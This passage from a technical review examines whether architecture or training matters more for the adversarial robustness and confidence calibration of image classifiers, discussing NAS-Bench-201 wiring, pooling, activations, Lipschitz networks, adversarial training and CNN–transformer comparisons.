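To isolate the effect of wiring, researchers have to train many designs in the same way. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ran the largest test of this kind in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, using NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of trained networks that share an overall plan and differ only in a small repeated block called a cell. A cell has four points joined by six connections. Each connection performs one of five operations: 1×1 convolution, 3×3 convolution, average pooling, passing the signal on unchanged, or blocking it. That allows 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks.

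The collection contains 19,398 networks, with each design trained separately for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. None had adversarial training. Jung and colleagues attacked all of them with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, one of AutoAttack's self-tuning versions of PGD, and Square Attack, with perturbation limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

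The 408 designs with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions have the same number of parameters. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40% (the abstract gives 20% to 41%). So wiring alone can nearly double this average. But the average includes some tiny budgets, so a network that scores 40% on it may have almost no robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Networks of equal size can also differ in clean accuracy, which probably explains part of the range.

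None of the 20 best of the 408 designs had a convolution on the direct connection from the cell's input to its output, and most placed their two convolutions one after the other. Jung and colleagues suggest, as a first observation, that stacking convolutions improves robustness. In the design with the best clean accuracy, replacing one particular 3×3 convolution with average pooling raised robust accuracy even though it left the network with fewer parameters, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

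How well a design did depended heavily on the attack and the data. Automated searches for designs that resist the fast gradient sign method at 1/255 found networks with 66% to 69% accuracy under that attack but only 21% to 23% under the self-tuning PGD, where the best design in the whole collection had 54%. Designs that did well under the fast gradient sign method on one dataset tended to do well on the others, but for the stronger attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or negative, so a design that resists PGD on CIFAR-10 may not resist it on other datasets. One possible reason is that strong attacks leave many undefended networks with hardly any correct predictions, so small accidental differences decide the ranking.

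Jung and colleagues also checked whether the slopes of the outputs predict the ranking. They measured the overall size of the Jacobian, the table of each output's derivative with respect to each pixel. Networks with smaller Jacobians tended to better withstand the fast gradient sign method and attacks with very small budgets. The relation broke down at larger budgets, especially for the self-tuning PGD, which is consistent with the limits of the linear account.

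In an appendix, Jung and colleagues recorded the average confidence on correct and wrong predictions for each network, attack and budget. They plot these averages for one case, the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. As the budget grows, confidence in correct predictions falls, while confidence in wrong predictions rises up to a certain budget and then falls.

The linear account predicts the rise. The fall probably reflects the weakness of a single-step attack, since one long step may end at a point where no class scores much higher than the others. Confidence in errors under PGD may not fall in the same way. A larger budget also adds errors on images that the network classified correctly at smaller budgets, and many of these images will be only just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

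The plot covers all 6,466 designs, but Jung and colleagues don't report how widely the designs differ at a given budget or relate confidence to wiring, size or clean accuracy. They found that wiring can double robust accuracy, but they report no similar result for confidence. Anyone could use the averages they recorded to compare the overconfidence of designs that have similar accuracy under the same attack. The comparison would need several budgets, because two designs whose confidence peaks at different budgets could rank in a different order depending on the budget. It couldn't include AUROC, which requires the confidence on each image rather than averages.

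### Pooling and activation functions

Grabinski and colleagues do report AUROC for individual components, including the layer that shrinks the image inside a convolutional network. The simplest way to halve the resolution is to keep every second value, but patterns too fine for the new grid then reappear as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. An attacker may be able to exploit this, because a fine pattern that nobody notices can turn into a coarse one that later layers respond to. Frequency low cut pooling prevents aliasing by splitting the signal into its frequencies and removing those too high for the smaller grid before shrinking it.

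The other component is the activation function. In some networks this function is learnable, meaning that training adjusts its shape along with the weights. Grabinski and colleagues took an adversarially trained network of this kind from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and compared it with a network with the same WideResNet architecture but ordinary ReLU units. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10.

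| Network | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, conventional training | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, ordinary pooling | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, frequency low cut pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, conventional training | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training, ReLU | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
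| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Among the adversarially trained networks, both components did better in every column. They also had better confidence distributions. The ResNet-18 with ordinary pooling had widely spread confidences, whereas the one with the new pooling was consistently confident when right and less confident when wrong. Ten more networks with the new pooling, trained from different random starting points, showed the same separation. Under attack, the WideResNet with learnable activations stayed highly confident in its correct predictions and was much less confident in its errors.

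The improvements are small, though. Under PGD, the new pooling is associated with a gain of 0.024 and the learnable activation with 0.012, while moving from conventional to adversarial training adds 0.865 and 0.686. The pairs also differ in more than one component. Different research groups trained the networks with different recipes, which could easily account for a difference of 0.012. Only one network in the RobustBench selection used an activation function other than ReLU, so that comparison rests on a single model, which Grabinski and colleagues themselves call "an arguably sparse basis".

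The evidence for the pooling layer is somewhat better. Grabinski and colleagues also compared several pooling methods combined with adversarial training. Frequency low cut pooling had the highest AUROC under both attacks and about the same AUROC as the baseline on clean images. Either component had only a marginal effect on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur.

Square Attack is an easier test than PGD, and its high values are partly due to how the attack works. According to Grabinski and colleagues, it stops once the label flips, so its errors tend to have low confidence in any network.

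A more systematic study of activation functions is now available, but it measures only accuracy. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one adversarial training method and changed nothing but the activation function. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 51.4% with ReLU, 51.7% with GELU, a common smooth alternative, and only 43.1% with another called ELU. The best result, 54.8%, came from a function whose curvature they could tune:

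σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

This function is close to ReLU but has a rounded corner at zero, which becomes sharper as α increases. Its second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. Robust accuracy peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10. This held for two network sizes, three adversarial training methods and both CIFAR datasets.

So changing only the activation function can shift robust accuracy by almost 12 points under equal training. Curvature doesn't fully explain the difference, because ELU has a higher maximum curvature than GELU and did far worse. Yu and colleagues trained each version only once and compared their tuned function with untuned alternatives, which probably makes theirs look a little better than it is. They don't report confidence, and there is no obvious reason why rounding ReLU's corner should limit confidence. Far from zero, their function is almost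 identical to ReLU, so a network that uses it should still become very confident far from the data.

The size of a network may also matter. On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared three networks that another group had adversarially trained. Under both attacks, confidence separated correct from wrong predictions best in the widest network and worst in the smallest. But they measured this with precision-recall curves, which are also higher for more accurate networks. The widest network classified 44.8% of the PGD images correctly and the smallest 31.9%, so the widest network's curve would have been higher even if their confidences had been equally informative.

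### Lower confidence everywhere

Some designs reduce confidence without making it a better guide to whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a two-class network has 95% confidence in its correct predictions and 90% in its errors. Halving all the logits lowers these figures to 81% and 75%, but a confidence threshold separates errors from correct predictions exactly as well as before.

Two designs in Grabinski and colleagues' collection seem to work largely in this way. One, hypersphere embedding, rescales the features and the weights of the last layer to a fixed length, so that each logit depends only on the angle between them. The other is an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, both were much less confident than the rest of the collection, whether their predictions were right or wrong. Grabinski and colleagues found them underconfident when right and comparatively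 confident when wrong, and concluded that such changes don't necessarily improve calibration.

For hypersphere embedding, the arithmetic of softmax offers a likely reason. If both lengths are 1, every logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence is then

e / (e + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.45,

however clear the image is. Designers can multiply the cosines by a constant to raise this ceiling, and that constant acts as an inverse temperature. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities has no such ceiling, but its confidence drops whenever the members disagree.

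These two designs are also the clearest sign in the collection that architecture can set the general level of confidence, because both were unusually unconfident with and without adversarial training. The conventionally trained versions are weak evidence because their clean accuracies were only 76.3% and 86.5%, compared with about 95% for most conventionally trained networks in the collection, and a less accurate network should be less confident. The adversarially trained versions are more convincing because their clean accuracies of 85.1% and 86.0% were typical of robust models.

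### Limits on how fast the logits can change

The most direct way to control confidence through architecture is to limit the slope of the logits. A network is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where f is the list of logits and both distances are Euclidean. Designers can guarantee this for any weights that training may find. They restrict each layer so that it can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and the product of the factors is an upper limit on L for the whole network.

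When an attack moves the image by at most ε in the L2 norm, the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2 · L · ε. If the correct class leads by a margin M on the clean image, no attack within the budget can change the label as long as M is larger than that. The same inequality limits confidence. If an attack does succeed, the confidence in the wrong label is at most

1 / (1 + e^−(√2·L·ε − M)).

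Researchers often use an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For an image that the network only just classifies correctly, so that M is close to zero, the limit at this budget is 0.67 if L is 1, 0.94 if L is 4, and indistinguishable from 1 if L is 32. These limits hold against every attack, including those not yet invented, which measurements of confidence can't guarantee.

However, a small L also restricts confidence on clean images. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained Lipschitz versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of L and compared them with ordinary networks. They measured calibration on clean images without temperature scaling, and robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5.

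| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Confidence compared with accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, conventional training | 92.95% | 4.72% | too high | 0.28% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training with PGD | 86.99% | 7.67% | too high | 61.88% |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | too low | 47.45% |
| Lipschitz, L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | too low | 51.80% |
| Lipschitz, L = 16 | 85.49% | 3.21% | too low | 46.14% |
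| Lipschitz, L = 32 | 86.73% | 1.60% | slightly too high | 41.93% |
| Lipschitz, L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | too high | 32.76% |

At L = 1, where the guaranteed limit on the confidence of errors is low, the network was badly underconfident on clean images. Its average confidence was only about 40%, although it was right 63% of the time. Calibration was best near L = 32, but there the limit is practically 1 for images with small margins, so the images most at risk have hardly any guarantee.

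Training with a smaller L changes what the network learns, unlike changing the temperature, which makes labels no harder to change. In these experiments, lowering L raised robust accuracy until the network could no longer fit the data well. Chiron and colleagues use the connection between L and temperature to adjust L during training. After every epoch, they fit a temperature on held-out images and divide L by it, which tightens the limit for an overconfident network and loosens it for an underconfident one. L settled at about 35, with an ECE of 0.79% and 43.29% robust accuracy. A version that also trained for larger margins reached 53.04% robust accuracy and kept its ECE at 1.17%, but its clean accuracy fell to 76.93%.

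Without adversarial training, the Lipschitz networks reached a robust accuracy of 42% or more, compared with 0.28% for the ordinary network. This gap can't be attributed to the limit on L alone, because the networks differed in other ways. The Lipschitz networks used an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero, and a normalisation layer that subtracts the average but doesn't rescale the signal. They also trained for about 2,200 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. An ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training had about 20 percentage points more robust accuracy than the Lipschitz network with L = 32, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

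Chiron and colleagues measured calibration only on clean images, so their results don't show how confident a Lipschitz network typically is when an attack succeeds. The formula gives an upper limit on that confidence, and the actual confidence may be well below it.

Limiting a network's slope can also guarantee measures of uncertainty other than confidence. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) covers methods that output a set of likely labels instead of one label with a confidence. These methods fit a threshold on held-out images. With a Lipschitz network, whose slope is limited, it is possible to calculate how far an attacker could shift the threshold by altering some of those images.

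*CalCErt* (2026) addresses confidence under attack more directly. It estimates how steeply a trained network's confidence changes around each image, then uses these estimates to bound calibration within each confidence bin under perturbation. The paper describes this as an exploratory first step, and its bounds depend on the particular images in each bin. The bounds also cover calibration but not accuracy, and an attack can degrade either one without degrading the other.

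## The view that training matters more than architecture

The argument that training matters more than architecture is based on comparisons of networks that have the same architecture but were trained differently. Two such networks can differ greatly in how confident their errors are if only one had adversarial training. The largest comparison covers 71 pairs of networks.

### One architecture, two kinds of training

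Grabinski and colleagues took 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard: 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a normal network with each CIFAR architecture for 125 epochs, using cross-entropy loss and no defence. For ImageNet they used existing normal networks, because their training recipe worked poorly there. They recorded the label and confidence of every prediction on clean images, images attacked with PGD, and images attacked with Square Attack.

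The normal CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The robust networks were less confident in general, and less overconfident than their normal counterparts on both clean and attacked images. Square Attack hardly changed the robust networks' average confidence, while the normal networks' average confidence fluctuated widely.

The AUROC results are more mixed. On clean images, confidence separated right from wrong predictions about equally well in the robust and normal networks. Under PGD, it still separated them in the robust networks but not in the normal ones. Grabinski and colleagues also compared correct predictions on clean images with errors on attacked ones. In this comparison, the normal networks' confidence again failed completely to separate the two under PGD, but under Square Attack it did almost as well as the robust networks' confidence.

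Under Square Attack, the normal networks matched or exceeded the robust ones in accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks overfit the attacks they were trained on, which mostly follow gradients as PGD does, whereas Square Attack was new to all the networks. In the workshop version of their paper, the normal CIFAR-10 networks kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under Square Attack. On ImageNet, the same attack at 4/255 reduced a normal ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%. The CIFAR-10 attack was evidently mild, so its weakness may explain why the robust networks showed little advantage as much as its unfamiliarity does.

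The robust networks were also less overconfident than their partners on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. But when a corruption changed the colours or contrast, as fog and saturation do, their confidence was a worse guide to which predictions were correct.

### A calibration error that looks too large

The average ECE of the CIFAR-10 networks seems to support the same conclusion more strongly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each group.

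| Networks | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.66 ± 0.12 |
| Robust | 0.19 ± 0.15 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |

An ECE of 0.67 is plausible under PGD, where the normal networks were nearly always wrong. On clean images it is very hard to explain. The gap in a bin can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome in that bin, so with u for underconfidence and o for overconfidence,

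ECE ≤ u · P(right) + o · P(wrong).

The appendix lists every network's clean accuracy, which averages about 92% for the normal partners. If they had 95% confidence when right and 80% when wrong, their ECE could be at most 0.92 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.11. For an ECE of 0.67, their average confidence in correct predictions would have to be at most about 0.36, even with 100% confidence in every error. That contradicts the finding that they were highly confident in all their predictions.

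Other measurements also disagree with it. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a clean ECE of 0.025 on CIFAR-10 for a normal WideResNet-28-10, one of the architectures in the 71 pairs.

The published details don't make clear what Grabinski and colleagues computed. Their definition of ECE raises each gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The usual ECE has p = 1, and an infinite p gives the maximum calibration error, but they state neither the p nor the bins they used. They describe the released package as a collection of models, and the paper's checklist mentions only network weights. A value of 0.67 would be unremarkable for the maximum calibration error on clean images, or for the average confidence in wrong predictions, so the table may report one of these instead. This is a guess,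 but the maximum calibration error under PGD should be higher than 0.68 if the networks were as confident as described.

The difference could reverse the conclusion for clean images. If 0.19 is an ordinary ECE for the robust networks, and the true figure for normal ones is nearer to 0.03 or 0.05, then adversarial training made clean calibration much worse. The CIFAR-100 averages don't support the original conclusion either. On clean images, they are 0.31 for normal networks and 0.30 for robust ones. Under PGD, they are 0.22 and 0.23, but the normal networks are wrong too often there for ECE to mean much.

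The findings on overconfidence and AUROC don't use ECE, and the workshop version bases its argument on those two measures. Grabinski and colleagues also write that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, but are consistently less overconfident. This narrower claim doesn't depend on what the 0.67 turns out to be.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

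Once a network classifies its training images correctly, ordinary training can keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images. The network misclassifies many of these for most of training, and larger logits increase the loss on them.

Suppose that a two-class network has a logit gap of +1 in favour of the correct class on 60% of its attacked training images and −1 on the other 40%. If training can only multiply all the logits by a factor s, the average loss is

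0.6 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.4 · log(1 + e^s).

This is lowest at s = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, where the network has 60% confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. The network is then calibrated on attacked images, as it would be after temperature scaling on those images.

If removing the attack raises every gap by 3 before scaling, the gaps become 4 and 2, and the network is right every time. Its confidence is about 0.84 on the first group and 0.69 on the second, or 0.78 on average, which is 22 points below its accuracy. Low confidence under attack and underconfidence on clean images therefore have the same cause in this example.

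Training pushes the network towards low confidence only while the network can't fit its attacked training images. This would explain why Seguin and colleagues saw logits on training images grow late in training. Adding many extra images should delay the point at which the network can fit them all.

Overlapping perturbation budgets lower confidence for another reason. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) illustrates it with a problem that has only two possible inputs, which are exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. The first occurs with probability p₀. An ordinary classifier can learn this perfectly. In adversarial training, however, the attacker can turn each input into the other, so the network has to fit both labels at both points. It does best by giving the first input's class a probability of p₀ everywhere. If p₀ is 0.7, it predicts that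 class with 70% confidence for both inputs and misclassifies 30% of clean examples. Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples doesn't help.

Adversarial training also makes the logits change more slowly around real images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of energy, which for a given class is the negative of its logit. During 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each attack raised the energy of the correct class and each weight update lowered it again. When Zhu and colleagues moved a real image in two random directions, its energy changed sharply in a normal network and much more gradually in an adversarially trained one. On a flatter surface, a perturbation of the same size changes the logits less. But Zhu and colleagues were explaining why robust classifiers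 can generate images and did not measure confidence, and random directions reveal little about the direction an attacker would choose.

### Training towards an even split

Standard adversarial training trains a network to assign full confidence to the correct label on every attacked image. Stutz and colleagues think this is why its protection ends so abruptly. On MNIST, a network trained against perturbations of up to 0.3 misclassified 1.7% of images attacked within that limit and 100% when the limit was raised to 0.4. They instead train the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows, until at the training limit it gives every class the same probability. A user can then reject any input that the network classifies with low confidence.

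For a perturbation δ and K classes, the target distribution is

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

They set ρ to 10, which makes the transition steep. With ten classes, a perturbation of one tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The correct class then has a target of 0.35 + 0.65/10 ≈ 0.41, and each of the other nine has about 0.065. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target for the correct class is 0.101, barely above an even split.

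Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, the attack used in training maximizes confidence in any wrong label, because a low-confidence error would be rejected. In the problem with two inputs, a network trained this way can classify both correctly. With p₀ = 0.7 and λ = 0 at the full budget, the best network has 85% confidence in the right label for the common input and 65% for the rare one.

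To test the method, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They then attacked each test image many times and counted the most confident error that passed the threshold. All the networks in the table are ResNet-20s, so the differences come from training. The error rates cover only images that passed the threshold, except in the first column of figures. The last column gives the share of attacked noise images that passed the threshold.

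| Data and training | Clean error, no rejection | Clean error | L∞, 0.03 | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 | Noise accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, normal | 3.6% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% |
| SVHN, adversarial, half of each batch | 3.4% | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 86.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial, whole batch | 5.9% | 4.6% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 81.0% |
| SVHN, confidence-calibrated | 2.9% | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 0% |
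| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, half of each batch | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, whole batch | 19.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 0% |

Every defended network was trained only against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.03. The new method's clearest gains are against attacks not used in training. On SVHN, it reduced the error under L2 attacks from more than 99% to 29%. On both datasets, it rejected every attacked noise image, while the other networks accepted most of them. It also lost much less accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images than standard adversarial training did.

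Against the familiar L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, however, it did slightly worse than standard adversarial training, and at double the budget hardly any network resisted. Training towards an even split didn't prevent confident errors within the very budget used in training. The figures also depend on a thorough search. On SVHN, the single most successful attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% for the new method, compared with 39.1% when Stutz and colleagues combined all their runs. For standard adversarial training, one run was almost enough. (Attacks designed specifically to defeat low confidence are a harder test still.)

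The method does little to improve calibration on clean images, despite its name. Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10s with and without it, using the same settings, and found that the method lowered ECE from 2.49% to 2.37% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 6.11% to 7.95% on CIFAR-100.

### Softer labels for fragile images

Qin and colleagues changed the labels of clean training images instead. They started from the idea that a network should have low confidence on images close to a decision boundary, and asked whether networks behave this way.

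For each clean test image, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the shortest perturbation, measured in the L2 norm, that changed the predicted label. They ranked the images by this length, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's average confidence and accuracy on the original images. They did this for a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

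Accuracy and confidence both rose from the most fragile group of images to the most robust, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for fragile images, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero for the most robust ones. ImageNet was a partial exception because its most fragile group was fairly well calibrated. Predictions on fragile images also varied more between networks trained from different random starting points.

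This fits the search by Bennette and colleagues, who found unexpected errors by looking for confident predictions that a small perturbation could overturn. Both results are about unaltered images, so running an attack on an image can reveal that the network was already too confident about the original.

The remedy builds on label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 1 for the correct class with something slightly lower and spreads the remainder over all classes. Ordinary label smoothing treats every image alike. Qin and colleagues give each of the ten groups its own target t for the correct class and adjust it after every epoch:

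t ← t − α · (confidence − accuracy)

They take the confidence and accuracy from the matching group of validation images, and α sets the size of the step. For example, if a group has 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and α is 0.1, a target of 1 falls to 0.98. They keep adjusting the target t, within the range 1/K to 1, as long as confidence and accuracy differ. They usually ranked the training images once, by attacking a normal network, but ranking them again during training gave slightly better results.

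| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 2.49% | 6.11% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23% | 2.65% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64% | 2.27% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Ensemble of normal networks | 0.90% | 2.21% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

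Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from better confidences. Using ten groups made the most difference on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where adaptive smoothing with a single group left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.6%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the ranking that takes more computation gave an ECE of 13.2%, only slightly better than the 14.0% from temperature scaling.

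These experiments support the view that training can greatly change calibration without changing the layers. They don't show whether this holds for attacked images, because Qin and colleagues attacked images only to rank them and never measured the confidence of the resulting errors. A network trained on clean images with softer labels is probably still easy to fool. Its errors might be less confident, but these results don't establish that.

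### The price on clean images

Recent measurements disagree about whether adversarial training makes networks underconfident or overconfident on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues consider 60% to 70% confidence typical of robust networks, which is at least 20 points too low for a network that is right about 90% of the time. But the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues was even more overconfident on clean images than its conventionally trained counterpart. The number of training images may explain the difference. Many of the leading robust networks train on millions of synthetic images and can't easily fit the adversarially perturbed versions, whereas a network trained on only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images can eventually fit the perturbed versions of those.

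A temperature below 1 can correct underconfidence on clean images, but it makes errors under attack more confident. For example, a two-class network might have 93% accuracy and 65% confidence on clean images, and 55% confidence in its errors under attack. Matching its clean confidence to its accuracy requires a temperature of about 0.24, which raises its confidence in those errors to 70%. A single temperature cannot calibrate such a network for both clean and attacked images.

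Part of the lower overconfidence in the 71 pairs therefore comes from the scale of the confidences, and a user who corrects calibration on clean inputs will lose that part. The AUROC results are harder to dismiss, because rescaling with a temperature never changes the order of the confidences with two classes and usually changes it only a little with ten. Rescaling could not explain why the AUROC under PGD was 0.09 for the conventionally trained ResNet-18 and 0.96 for an adversarially trained one.

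Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 in the collection classified 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a normally trained model of the same architecture reached 95.3%. A hospital that rarely faces attackers would get less confident diagnoses, but more of them would be wrong. However, better training has reduced this loss of accuracy considerably.

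### How equal were the pairs?

Two networks with the same architecture can differ in more than adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues trained all the normal CIFAR networks without external data, even when the robust network with the same architecture had used it. Some of the difference in confidence could come from the extra images.

The normal training recipe also worked poorly for some architectures. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but in 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs the robust network was more accurate on them than its normal partner. One robust WideResNet-70-16 reached 92.2%, while its partner reached 87.9%. Judging by the listed accuracies, many robust networks shared a partner, leaving only about two dozen different normal networks for CIFAR-10, so the 49 comparisons are not independent.

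One flaw probably works against the main finding. The normal networks had a weight decay of 0.01, 20 times the value that Grabinski and colleagues used for their own networks with frequency low cut pooling. More weight decay tends to reduce miscalibration, so a more typical recipe would probably have made the normal networks even more confident in their errors. The CIFAR-100 results suggest the same. An ECE of 0.22 under PGD means that the normal networks' errors had an average confidence of only about 0.2 to 0.3, whereas Hein and colleagues measured 0.999 for an ordinary network under a stronger attack.

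In the ResNet-20 experiments by Stutz and colleagues, every method used the same images, so extra data can't explain the differences between methods. The effect was in the same direction but appeared smaller. On SVHN, standard adversarial training only slightly lowered the confidence of adversarial examples when the attacker searched for confident errors. How much training helps therefore depends on whether the attacker is trying to change labels or raise confidence.

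A more basic limitation is that all 71 robust networks are ResNets or close relatives. The study therefore compares a very large change in training, from no defence to full adversarial training, with fairly small changes in layers and wiring. It is good evidence that training matters more than the choice among residual networks, but it does not show how a very different kind of network would compare.

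### The leaderboards in 2026

The history of RobustBench supports the training view for accuracy, though not directly for confidence. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 entry was still a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network among the 71 pairs had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is now close to that of ordinary networks, so adversarial training lowers it much less than it used to, provided the network is trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

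The comparison is closer on CIFAR-100, where the most robust network in the 71 pairs was a WideResNet-70-16 with 69.15% clean and 36.88% robust accuracy. The RobustBench leader in April 2026 had the same basic architecture but trained with 50 million synthetic images, and it reached 75.22% and 42.66%. Most of that gain must have come from the training.

MeanSparse, which ranked second on both leaderboards, adds an operation to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators adapted the gradient attacks to the new operation, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. In both cases, the change in architecture appeared to help only because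 AutoAttack wasn't suited to it.

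## Whether convolutional networks and transformers still differ after equal training

If architecture itself matters, convolutional networks and vision transformers should still differ when trained equally well on the same data. The 71 pairs from Grabinski and colleagues can't show whether they do, because all the robust networks are ResNets or close relatives. The study by Jung and colleagues can't either, because it varied only a small convolutional cell. Other studies compare the two families, but most measure either accuracy under attack or confidence on unattacked images.

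### The early case for transformers

The first comparisons favoured transformers. According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), one group had blamed convolutions for making networks more vulnerable to attacks, and another had found that transformers cope better with corrupted and unusual images if they have enough training data. Bai and colleagues object that these comparisons were uneven because they set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with about 86 million, and some of the networks also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still cites the claim that transformers are more robust as the reason for testing a vision transformer alongside a ResNet.

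Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 networks from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and concluded that architecture is "a major determinant" of it. The best-calibrated families were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. MLP-Mixer mixes information between image patches with fully connected layers instead of attention, so attention alone can't explain the result. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the absence of convolutions matters more.

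They reached their conclusion by ruling out model size and the amount of pre-training data as explanations. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, so each family had its own curve of accuracy against ECE. At any given accuracy, vision transformers had a lower ECE than BiT, a family of ResNets, and changing the size of a BiT network did not close the gap. More pre-training data didn't help either. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT network pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively.

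The differences also held on altered images. As blur, pixelation and similar corruptions became more severe, calibration worsened more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than in the other families, even with a temperature fitted on clean images.

Minderer and colleagues varied size, the amount of pre-training data and the length of pre-training, but their argument by elimination leaves out training recipes, which also differed between the families. Their finding about data is also disputed. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 published ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that training on a larger dataset improved calibration in both convolutional networks and transformers. Temperature scaling may explain part of the disagreement, since it removes any general overconfidence that extra data might have reduced. Hesse and colleagues also found that the larger dataset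 made transformers less robust to attacks. Unequal pre-training could therefore make transformers look better calibrated and less robust than they would be on equal data.

### Equal size and equal accuracy

Bai and colleagues tried to compare the two architectures fairly under attack. They chose DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters that needs no training data beyond ImageNet, and trained it and a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs each. Their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to zero.

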